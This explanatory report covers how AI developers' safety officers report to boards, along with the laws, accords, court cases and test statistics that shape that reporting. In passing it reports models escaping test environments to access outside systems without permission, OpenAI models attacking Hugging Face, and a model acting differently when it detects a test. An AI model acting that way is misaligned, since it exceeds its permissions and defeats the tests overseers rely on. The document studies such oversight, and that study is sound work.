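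In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed two breaches that it judged to pose minimal risk. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting the model try many times and keeping the best answer. The second breach is more like the invented dispute than it first appears, because the officer in that dispute suspects that a patient attacker would do better than the testers did.

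That officer could not use this channel, though, because neither the officer nor the chief executive breaks a rule by interpreting "reliably" differently. The third-party check that Anthropic commissions about once a year has the same gap, since it examines whether the company followed its main procedures but not whether its conclusions were right.

### The people who receive Anthropic's reports

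Anthropic's board has seven seats. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus the company filed on 26 October before listing its shares, names Dario Amodei, the chief executive, as a member and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, as chair. The safety officer's reports to the board therefore go to two managers whose decisions they cover. The policy does not promise the officer a meeting without them.

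The board also has a smaller safety and risk committee that includes none of the company's managers. In late October, its members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story published by KSL. Neither is an AI researcher, but Novartis cannot sell a drug until regulators have seen the trial data, so Narasimhan has presumably dealt with awkward results shortly before a launch.

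Sharma describes the committee's job as helping to oversee the safety and security of models. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, however, the officer's reports go to the full board and the Trust, and the committee has no task. It is also not obvious that directors decide on releases. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) that he didn't think he had seen any explicit mandate for the company to defer to the board on such a question.

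Besides giving the Trust its Risk Reports, Anthropic must brief it regularly on model training, evaluations, safeguards and risk analyses. Trustees reportedly often attend board meetings. In July, Anthropic (2026) announced that Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, had joined the Trust. The Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs followed in October (Kahn, 2026).

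A former central banker knows a good deal about institutions that avoid recognizing their own risks. But the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the Trust still looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. That would limit what it can do with a briefing on evaluations. The safety researcher Paul Christiano, who now helps oversee OpenAI, was one of the first trustees in 2023.

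### OpenAI's advisers and its safety committee

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does much of what Anthropic's officer does. It assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. According to Stokel-Walker, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone designated in his place then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. Unlike Dario Amodei, who needs his officer's agreement, Altman can therefore overrule his advisers.

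It is unclear whether OpenAI's head of safety has a right to go to the directors, or how that post relates to the advisory group.

OpenAI's directors have more explicit power over a release than Anthropic's. In October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation, it signed a memorandum with California's attorney general. The memorandum lets the Safety and Security Committee require changes to safety procedures or halt a model's release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.

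If the hypothetical case arose at OpenAI, the committee could accept the chief executive's reading of "reliably" and still stop the release.

OpenAI's committee would first have to hear about the 4 in 50, and OpenAI's arrangements are much clearer about what the committee can do than about what anyone must tell it. The two employees who warned that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models wrote to executives. The committee's power to halt a release is of little use if it learns of a problem after the release. Anthropic's board is weaker but better informed on paper, because there is a written list of documents it must receive.

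The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. The foundation owns 26% of the company and can appoint and remove all of its directors. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning, chairs the committee and sits only on the foundation's board. Christiano joined in September 2026. He led research on aligning AI systems at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

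Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reports that Christiano is joining the boards of both the foundation and the company. Stokel-Walker's later, more specific account describes Christiano as a director of the foundation and a non-voting observer on the company's board.

The difference matters because many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks it is hard for such directors "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". A committee member who votes only at the foundation has less reason to be swayed by profits. Aprill's more basic complaint is that outsiders can hardly tell how well such a company is governed because the law requires it to publish so little.

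### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Nvidia

Among the other large developers, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Nvidia all have published safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found no officer like Anthropic's in any of them, so as of December 2025, these frameworks did not identify a senior person responsible for telling the directors about a dangerous result.

Someone may well report to the board on safety in practice. Outsiders can't tell, for example, whether the chief executive of Google DeepMind briefs Alphabet's directors before every release. But a new chief executive could drop an unwritten practice without anyone outside the company noticing.

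Two of the four are also part of larger groups, which makes the route to the board longer. Google DeepMind is under Alphabet's board, which also oversees search, advertising and cloud computing. xAI is under SpaceX's board, which also oversees a rocket launch business. Meta and Nvidia have their own boards, but training frontier models is only part of what either company does, and Nvidia makes most of its money from chips.

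At Anthropic or OpenAI, a serious problem with a new model is serious for the whole company, and the directors will expect to hear about it. At a conglomerate, managers have to decide that the problem is important enough for the board's agenda. Managers three levels above the safety team can easily regard a test result that the team considers borderline as a minor detail.

Listed companies in the United States must have an audit committee of independent directors, and Alphabet, Meta, Nvidia and, since June 2026, SpaceX are all listed. A listed developer could send its safety officer's reports to this committee instead of creating a new one. But audit committees mainly oversee the company's accounts, and their members tend to know more about finance than about safety tests such as simulated break-ins. The voluntary White House accord may lead more companies to set up a dedicated safety committee.

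### Whether the board can act on a report

A safety officer's report to the board is only as useful as the directors' power to act on it, which depends partly on who can replace them. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg owns less than 15% of the shares but controls more than half of the votes, so he could vote out directors who blocked a release he wanted. SpaceX also gave Elon Musk shares with extra votes before its listing. A safety officer at either company might report directly to the board, but the directors in effect keep their seats only as long as the chief executive allows.

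Anthropic's founders have a similar advantage in ordinary votes. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of some directors. The Trust alone elects the others, who form a majority of the board. According to Stokel-Walker, in practice the Trust chooses four directors and the founders can choose three, so the founders cannot outvote the Trust's directors as long as those four agree.

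In early October 2026, one of the Trust's four seats on Anthropic's board was vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three others. Under the company's charter at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, so he would have had the casting vote if the board had split evenly over whether to overrule him.

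As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, the founders and employees together can also overrule the Trust. The president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the nominations and corporate governance committee, which stock exchange rules would normally reserve for independent directors. The company is exempt from this check on its managers because the Trust's power over the board, which is also meant to check them, makes Anthropic a "controlled company".

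Few shareholders could enforce the Trust's terms. To sue over the trust agreement, an investor or group must have held at least 10% of the votes for a year, excluding the trustees' shares and the founders' special share, and must keep them until the case ends. KSL gives the company's expected value as $1.5 trillion, a tenth of which is $150 billion. Nonvoting shares lower the actual price of a qualifying stake, but hardly to a level that a dissatisfied pension fund would pay in order to sue. The voting trustees, Anthropic itself and the founders' company can also enforce the agreement.

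A safety officer who disagrees with the chief executive is probably better placed at Anthropic than at Meta. Anthropic's founders alone cannot remove the directors the Trust elects, and the Trust can replace a director who ignores a serious warning. But it cannot do so in the week before a release, and it was not designed to. Anthropic expected from the start that the trustees would focus on extreme events and long-range issues and stay out of day-to-day decisions.

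OpenAI's directors had firmer legal control than a safety officer's reporting line gives a board. They dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, but pressure from employees and investors brought him back within four days.

Stokel-Walker reports that an independent review found the directors acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety. What exactly happened remains in dispute. The episode is still relevant to safety officers because the employees and investors did not need a vote to reverse the decision, only the ability to leave or take their money elsewhere.

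The committee's present power to halt a release may be easier to use than a power to dismiss the chief executive. Dismissing a popular chief executive threatens everybody's job and shares, so directors will put it off until they are certain. Holding back one model for a month is a smaller step that they can reverse if they are wrong, and they might take it on evidence of 4 successes in 50. They would still face customers who had expected the model and staff who had spent a year on it.

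Sharma proposes that a board prepare for this by having the chief financial officer work out the cost of a 90-day delay before the board approves a launch. The sum would include computing bills that continue regardless, obligations to customers and the effect on employees' pay. He also wants anyone who overrides a pause to give their name and reasons before the release. Both ideas would take little effort. The first would have helped in the invented case, where the chief executive knows what a two-month delay would cost but the directors do not.

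Recent events show that developers can delay training when their leaders want to. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training phase of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to give engineers time to develop better safeguards. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote hours later that they had taken a similar step. Executives announced both decisions, and it is unclear what the directors contributed. A delay is easier when the chief executive favours it, and a reporting line to the board exists mainly for cases where the chief executive does not.

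### The tests of directness, company by company

Anthropic's arrangement is the best documented, so its gaps are the easiest to find. "Unclear" in the table means that public accounts do not give a clear answer, though a company may have an internal rule that does. The last row shows who can replace the directors, because the six tests do not cover this.

| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Nvidia |
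|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Full board and the Trust, usually after the decision | Chief executive receives the advisory group's recommendations; what the committee receives is unclear | Unclear; no executive risk officer in their frameworks as of December 2025 |
| Who may edit it | Chief executive must approve it; staff criticism goes to the board with it | Unclear | Unclear |
| Private meetings | None promised in the policy | Unclear, though the committee's chair is not on the company's board | Unclear |
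| Appointment, pay and dismissal | Not covered in the policy | Unclear | Unclear |
| Raising a matter unasked | Prompt notice of confirmed breaches that pose a material safety risk; no stated right to raise a disagreement | Unclear | Unclear |
| Duty to answer | Explicit approval needed only if rivals' risks play a major role | Committee can halt a release; any duty to reply is unclear | Unclear |
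| Who can replace the directors | The Trust for four of seven; the founders' votes decide the rest | The OpenAI Foundation, for all of them | Zuckerberg at Meta; Musk has extra votes at SpaceX |

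## What laws and public commitments require

A company can rewrite its own policies, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. Laws and public commitments are harder to change, and since 2025 several have covered how developers handle severe risks. They specify what a developer must tell the government in much more detail than what its managers must tell its directors. California's emergency agency, for example, receives regular summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally, but the law does not require anyone to send those summaries to the developer's board.

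### The four layers of the White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and "super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the six leaders as Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Elon Musk (xAI), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta).

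Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the wording, which commits each company to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also keep the models from breaking into other systems.

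2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.

3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.

4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams running the controls and from the internal and external checkers. It must also make sure that the company fixes what they find.

The fourth layer comes close to a direct reporting line because the reports go to independent directors, and the committee's duty to get problems fixed is stronger than a duty to reply. But the accord does not prevent managers from editing the reports or promise anyone a private meeting or protection from dismissal. It also does not set how often the committee should hear from anyone. A chief executive could combine all three reports into one slide deck, present it once a year and still arguably comply.

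The accord does not require a named officer or an attestation. The text reproduced in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) assigns duties to companies, teams, auditors and a committee, with no obvious place for the safety officer. A company could put the officer in charge of its internal checking team, but at Anthropic the officer would then be checking releases they had approved.

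The hypothetical result of 4 break-ins in 50 attempts would fall within the first layer because it concerns cybersecurity. However, the checkers have to assess whether controls are "operating as intended", and they were if the testers ran the evaluation properly and recorded the score. The disagreement over the word "reliably" might therefore never appear in the reports to the committee.

### The deadlines

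The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December 2026 the six companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on two, according to the White House statement as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* and by Stan. SpaceX, which owns xAI, is now listed in xAI's place.

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls.
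- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance with the accord.

Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor hired on the last day of December would have 31 days before the committee's target date, less than the six to eight weeks that Gomez and colleagues allow for even a limited review. Unless a company already has an auditor at work, the committee's first meeting will probably be about plans. The meeting could still be useful if the directors decide which results they want to see and how soon.

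The accord does not oblige companies to report to the government, but the task force wants them to. In October its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for developers to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October. It has until 12 February 2027, 120 days after that meeting, to settle how the government should handle the technology.

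### Whether a voluntary accord can work

The accord is voluntary and states no consequences for a company that ignores it, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes. Trump called it "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that would deal with misuse, but left out the Federal Trade Commission. The omission is odd because the commission polices deceptive business claims, and it could still act against a company that falsely advertised its compliance with the accord.

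Supporters differ on how much the accord achieves. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". Zuckerberg also described it as a start. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers it in many ways a positive step that leaves some questions about governing AI unanswered.

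Critics mostly object to companies supervising themselves. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, complains that developers can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who wants legal liability and regulation instead because the public bears the consequences of unsafe decisions.

Wheeler's complaint applies well to the board committee, because the company decides which directors count as independent, what the checkers examine and how much of it the committee reads. A safety officer at a company with no such committee would still gain something from the accord, since the officer would have a committee chair to contact.

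Earlier pledges give some idea of what to expect. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half, and most of the companies scored zero for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The scores reflect what companies disclosed, so some may have done more than they published. The new accord also leaves outsiders dependent on what companies disclose, because it does not require a company to publish what its committee heard.

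### The European code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, defines responsibilities more precisely. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models, which the EU's AI Act treats as posing "systemic risk". Companies that sign the code can use it to show they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

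The chapter describes four jobs. A committee of the supervisory board, or another independent body, oversees how the company manages severe risks. The executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the risk management process. Someone such as a head of internal audit gives the supervisory board assurance that the process is adequate.

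The monitoring executive is roughly a safety officer. Unlike the White House accord, the code adds the condition that this person must not also run research or product development. The last safety officer Anthropic announced was also its chief science officer, and OpenAI was reportedly about to put research and safety under one executive. Neither company is necessarily breaking the code, which treats separating these jobs as one sufficient way to meet the commitment. Either company may also have given the monitoring role to someone else, so their European regulators might want to ask who has it.

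The code is vaguer about what the directors receive. The person giving assurance has to report to the supervisory board or its equivalent, but the code sets no timetable and gives the monitoring executive no explicit right to go to the directors alone. Under the code, companies should give risk staff enough independence to make unbiased assessments and let them challenge decisions.

Developers' duties to the state are much more exact. A signatory must give the EU's AI Office its safety framework within five business days of confirming it. It must also submit a report on each model by the time the model goes on the market, though in some cases the full report can follow up to 15 business days later. The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm, such as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

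The model report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. With 4 successes among the 50 attempts, five randomly chosen transcripts would include at least one success about 35% of the time. An official in Brussels could therefore read the transcript of a successful break-in that no director at the company had seen.

The code has no penalties of its own. Under the AI Act, the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fine would be for breaking the Act, so poor reporting to the board would probably matter mainly as evidence that the company had managed its risks badly.

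### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must describe the company's internal governance, but the law leaves open whether that includes the board.

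One provision that does involve directors requires large developers to give employees who work on severe risks an anonymous channel for reporting concerns. At least once a quarter, the company must share those reports and its responses with its officers and directors. It need not share a report with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in it. This partly fills a gap in Anthropic's policy, which has no special rule for complaints about the chief executive.

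A safety officer is probably one of the employees the channel protects, since SB 53 covers people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. But the officer needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. Four break-ins on a simulated company network might not qualify. Even if they did, a quarterly report could arrive long after the release.

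The state receives more regular information than the directors do. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they have given the office, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. A bad test result is not an incident, so the state would not learn about the 4 in 50 from incident reports either.

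California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a company fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework. The duty to share complaints with directors is in the Labor Code with the whistleblower protections, so this penalty does not appear to cover it. An employee would probably have to go to court to enforce it.

The duty to follow a published framework could turn a company's promise to inform its board into a legal obligation. Anthropic, however, publishes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the California law and treats its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains the promises to the board, as voluntary. Companies have an incentive to put less in the document that the state can enforce, because each added commitment is another way to break the law. A careful lawyer may, for example, advise against including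 a deadline for telling the directors.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rewrite much of it to resemble California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report safety incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

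The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. The rewritten law appears to omit that requirement, and it doesn't require anything like California's quarterly report to directors. The choice of regulator may matter eventually, because the same department already requires the heads of information security at the financial firms it supervises to report to their boards in writing at least once a year, and it would almost certainly notice that AI developers have no such rule.

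| Instrument | What directors must receive | What the state must receive | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Reports from control teams, internal checkers and external auditors; no set frequency | Nothing under the accord itself | No stated penalty |
| EU code, with the AI Act | Assurance that risk management is adequate; no set frequency | Framework, report on each model, incidents within 2 to 15 days | Fines under the Act of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
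| California's SB 53 | Employees' reports through the anonymous channel, and the company's responses, at least quarterly | Summaries of internal-use risks, normally quarterly; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation of the main duties; employees can sue under the whistleblower part |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | No specific report | Safety incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

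None of the four requires a safety officer to sign a statement to the board about a model's safety.

### Delaware's duty of oversight

Company law makes directors responsible for finding out about problems in their company. In Delaware this duty comes from *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, which the Court of Chancery decided in 1996. Caremark, a health-care company, had paid about $250 million after investigations into illegal payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Shareholders accused the directors of failing to notice the illegal payments. Chancellor William Allen approved a modest settlement and explained that a board must make a good-faith attempt to set up a system that brings important information to it.

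Delaware's Supreme Court confirmed in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) that directors can breach their duty of oversight by failing to set up any reporting system, or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring it, for instance by disregarding obvious warning signs.

For two decades, hardly anyone won such a case. That began to change with *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which concerned Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company that made almost nothing but ice cream. Its products caused a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. According to the complaint, managers had received alarming test results for years, but the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The minutes of the board's meetings did not mention the warnings.

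Blue Bell replied that it followed food regulations, that inspectors visited its plants and that managers kept the board informed about operations. The Supreme Court found this insufficient and let the suit proceed, because food safety was "mission critical" for an ice cream maker and the directors needed their own system for monitoring it. An AI developer with an excellent safety team could be in the same position if the team's findings had no regular way of reaching the board.

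The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two 737 MAX aircraft had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The plaintiffs alleged that the board's audit committee concentrated on financial risks, that the board heard about aircraft safety only when managers chose to mention it, and that the directors treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The court allowed claims that the directors had failed to set up a system for monitoring safety and had ignored the warning from the first crash. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, and Boeing agreed to add a director with experience in aviation or product safety.

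In both cases, the judges decided only that the accusations, if true, were serious enough for the suit to continue. Those rulings led to large settlements, and no court held the directors liable.

The McDonald's decision of 2023 extended the duty of oversight to officers, partly because directors depend on them for information. An officer may even have to report an especially obvious warning sign from outside his or her own area. Weeks later the court dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors, who had responded to the company's harassment problem. Directors who learn of a problem and honestly try to fix it are fairly safe from liability, even if they fail, which should reassure a board that worries about the legal risk of being told about problems.

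The duty applies to corporate officers, a legal category that normally includes a company's president and other top executives, so whether it covers a safety officer may depend on rank. A "head of safety" three levels below the chief executive may legally be an ordinary employee despite the title. Making the safety officer a corporate officer would therefore add a personal legal duty to report upward.

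### A board that never asked

Suppose the hypothetical developer releases its model and criminals use it to shut down a chain of hospitals. The company loses customers, pays settlements and falls sharply in value. Could shareholders make the directors pay for these losses if the directors had never asked for a safety report?

The shareholders would first demand the board's minutes and meeting papers. If these covered revenue, chips and hiring but never the dangers of the models, the omission would help the suit, as a similar omission did against Blue Bell. The directors could not easily blame management for not informing them, because a Delaware director has a right to inspect company records for any purpose reasonably related to the job, and any of them could have requested the fifty transcripts.

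The shareholders would then argue that model safety is mission critical. That argument seems strong for Anthropic or OpenAI, whose main products are their models, but less so for Alphabet, where a court might treat model safety as one of many important risks.

The earlier incidents would help too. Mascellino notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and accessed outside systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta have disclosed testing incidents of their own. Directors who read about these incidents and still asked no questions would look similar to Boeing's directors after the first crash.

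Even so, the shareholders would probably lose. Allen called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff, and it remains so for several reasons.

The main obstacle for shareholders is proving bad faith. They have to show that directors knew they were neglecting their duty; carelessness is not enough. Almost any real attempt at oversight defeats the claim that there was no system. In a suit over the 2020 hacking of the software company SolarWinds, the committee responsible for cybersecurity had allegedly not reported to the full board for more than two years. The court still dismissed the case, because the committee existed and its failings did not amount to bad faith.

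The White House accord could therefore do more to protect directors from lawsuits than to inform them. A company that creates a committee and holds one meeting in January 2027 will find it much easier to defeat a claim that it had no reporting system. Shareholders would then have to prove that the committee deliberately ignored warnings, which is difficult if managers never sent it any.

Directors are also harder to hold liable when a company takes a business risk than when it breaks the law. Blue Bell and Boeing both worked under detailed safety regulation. SolarWinds was the victim of a crime, and the court doubted that directors could be liable for failing to guard against that risk when the company had broken no law. In 2009 the court also refused to hold Citigroup's directors liable for failing to foresee losses on mortgages. A developer whose model is misused by criminals looks more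 like SolarWinds than Blue Bell.

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act may give shareholders stronger grounds to sue directors. Under California's SB 53, a developer that breaks its own published framework violates the law, and shareholders could ask what the directors did to prevent it. The state's penalty is at most $1 million, but a Delaware suit can seek the company's whole loss. For directors of a very valuable company, the risk of such a suit may matter more than the penalty.

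Shareholders also face a procedural obstacle, because the claim belongs to the company and the board normally decides whether to sue. Shareholders can take over only if they persuade the court that at least half of the directors could not judge the matter impartially. Any money they win goes to the company, not to the hospitals. People outside the company have to sue under other laws. For example, Duball reports that lawyers filed a class action under a Californian computer-crime statute after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.

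### Developers outside Delaware

Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Alphabet, the parent of the British company Google DeepMind, are incorporated in Delaware. Meta has long been a Delaware corporation too, though the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that it was considering reincorporating in Texas.

SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so xAI now belongs to a Texas company. Texas courts have decided far fewer cases than Delaware courts about directors who failed to inform themselves, and a 2025 Texas law strengthened the presumption that directors acted in good faith. The law also lets a listed company require shareholders to hold as much as 3% of its shares before they can bring these suits, which would be a $30 billion stake in a company worth $1 trillion.

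Microsoft is incorporated in Washington state, Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China, so Delaware's cases do not bind their boards. A Microsoft director could still learn from Blue Bell's minutes.

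## Internal tests compared with the market data used in finance

The law can help a report reach the directors, but it doesn't improve the evidence in the report. Banks have better evidence about some of their risks than AI developers do, because outsiders put their own money behind many of the prices that a bank's risk officer uses.

### How a bank's risk officer uses prices

Suppose a bank owns $1 billion of government bonds. Other investors trade the same bonds all day, so each evening the bank can value its holdings at market prices that its own staff did not choose. Its daily profit or loss is the change in that value since the previous evening, plus whatever its traders made or lost on the day's deals.

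For assets that trade less often, someone at the bank may have to choose a price, and traders whose bonuses depend on profits have a reason to choose a high one. A unit independent of the traders therefore checks prices against outside sources at least monthly. Under *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, from the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, a bank also compares the outside prices in its risk model with the prices its traders and accountants use, looks for differences that are consistently in one direction, and makes the results available to its supervisor. Under guidance from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the committee, a material difference between reliable outside information and the bank's own valuation is grounds for challenging the valuation method.

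The risk officer uses past price changes to estimate value at risk, the loss that the bank should exceed on only a stated share of days. If the one-day value at risk is $10 million at 99%, the bank should lose more than $10 million on about 1 trading day in 100. The figure doesn't measure how much more the bank could lose on those days, so losses of $11 million and $1 billion count the same.

### The Basel backtest

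A backtest compares earlier risk estimates with the losses that followed. Many banks were already backtesting when the Basel Committee wrote its original rules for the test, according to the BIS document containing those rules. Under the committee's current *Internal models approach*, a bank counts how often its losses exceeded its 99% value at risk over the past 250 trading days, roughly a year. An accurate model should produce 250 × 0.01 = 2.5 such exceedances on average. The committee divides the possible counts into three zones.

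| Zone | Exceedances in 250 days | Chance for an accurate 99% model | Chance for a model that really covers only 97% of days | Multiplier in the capital requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 89.2% | 12.8% | 1.50 |
| Amber | 5 to 9 | 10.8% | 65.1% | 1.70 to 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | About 0.03% | 22.1% | 2.00, or the bank may lose the right to use the model |

A model that covers only 97% of days misses three times as many as it should, yet it still has about a one in eight chance of a green result. A model that covers 98% has a 44% chance. The committee concluded that no single cut-off could identify bad models without also penalising good ones, so the test has an amber zone.

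The bank counts exceedances in two ways, and the higher count applies. The first uses the actual profit or loss. The second revalues the previous evening's holdings at the new prices, so that fees and the day's trading can't hide a fault in the model. The bank must also explain every exceedance in writing, and a day with missing data counts as an exceedance.

A developer could adopt the rule on missing data immediately. If ten of the fifty attempts in the invented case crashed, a Basel-style count would add them to the four break-ins, giving 14 of 50, or 28%. That estimate is too high, but it would give the test team a strong reason to fix the network and rerun the ten attempts.

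### Five differences in the evidence

| | Bank's risk officer, for traded assets | Safety officer |
|---|---|---|
| Who produces the evidence | Buyers and sellers outside the bank | Mostly the developer's own staff |
| How often it arrives | Every trading day | Mostly in batches around a release |
| Whether outcomes later check it | Yes, the next day | Seldom, and sometimes never |
| Whether the past resembles the future | Usually, until a crisis | Less, because each model differs from the last |
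| Whether the thing measured can react | Traders can react; a bond cannot | The model itself may react |

The most important difference between internal AI tests and market data is how hard it is to check the tests against outcomes. A bank that slightly underestimates its risk usually finds out through a series of modest losses. If a safety officer judges that a model gives almost no help to someone building a biological weapon, and a year passes without an attack, the officer may have been right, or nobody may have tried. If an attack does happen, investigators may never learn which model the attackers used. Stelling and colleagues point out that some possible harms are irreversible or global, which removes the feedback that let other industries learn gradually from accidents.

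Past results are also a worse guide for the safety officer than for a risk officer in finance. A government bond is much the same asset from one week to the next, but AI models improve quickly. The evaluator METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human time, that the model completes half the time. In METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that time horizons on its mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. At that pace the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, so a reassuring test result from last year comes from a much weaker model.

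People in banks do react to measurement. A trader who knows the formula can take a bet that earns a little on most days but has a 0.5% chance each day of losing a fortune. Because that chance is below 1%, a 99% value at risk can miss the loss completely. But only the trader can game the measure, since the asset does not respond to being measured. An AI model may itself behave differently when it detects a test, so even an honest, careful test team can get a misleading result.

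### What ten thousand clean tests prove

Suppose a developer tests whether a model will give dangerous instructions, and it refuses in all 10,000 trials. This result doesn't prove that the model is safe, and simple arithmetic shows how much risk remains.

If the model fails each independent trial with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate consistent with zero failures at 95% confidence. For large n, this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 10,000 trials and no failures, the bound is about 3 in 10,000. If people use the model 100 million times a day and each use carries that risk, it could fail 30,000 times a day.

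This is an upper bound, and the true rate may be far lower or even zero. Most of those 100 million uses will also be ordinary requests, such as recipes and spreadsheets. If all 10,000 trials were attacks and only one use in 10,000 is an attack, the upper bound falls to 3 failures a day. Whether 3 is tolerable depends on what the model provides when it fails.

The bound offers little reassurance when the test is small. If the model in the invented case had failed all 50 of its break-in attempts, the developer still couldn't rule out a success rate of nearly 6% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who tried twenty times would have about a 70% chance of getting in.

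Even these bounds favor the developer, because they assume independent trials. Test writers rarely invent 10,000 separate scenarios, but they might write 100 and have a program rephrase each one 100 times. If the model responds the same way to every version of a scenario, the developer has effectively run 100 trials, and the bound is 3 in 100.

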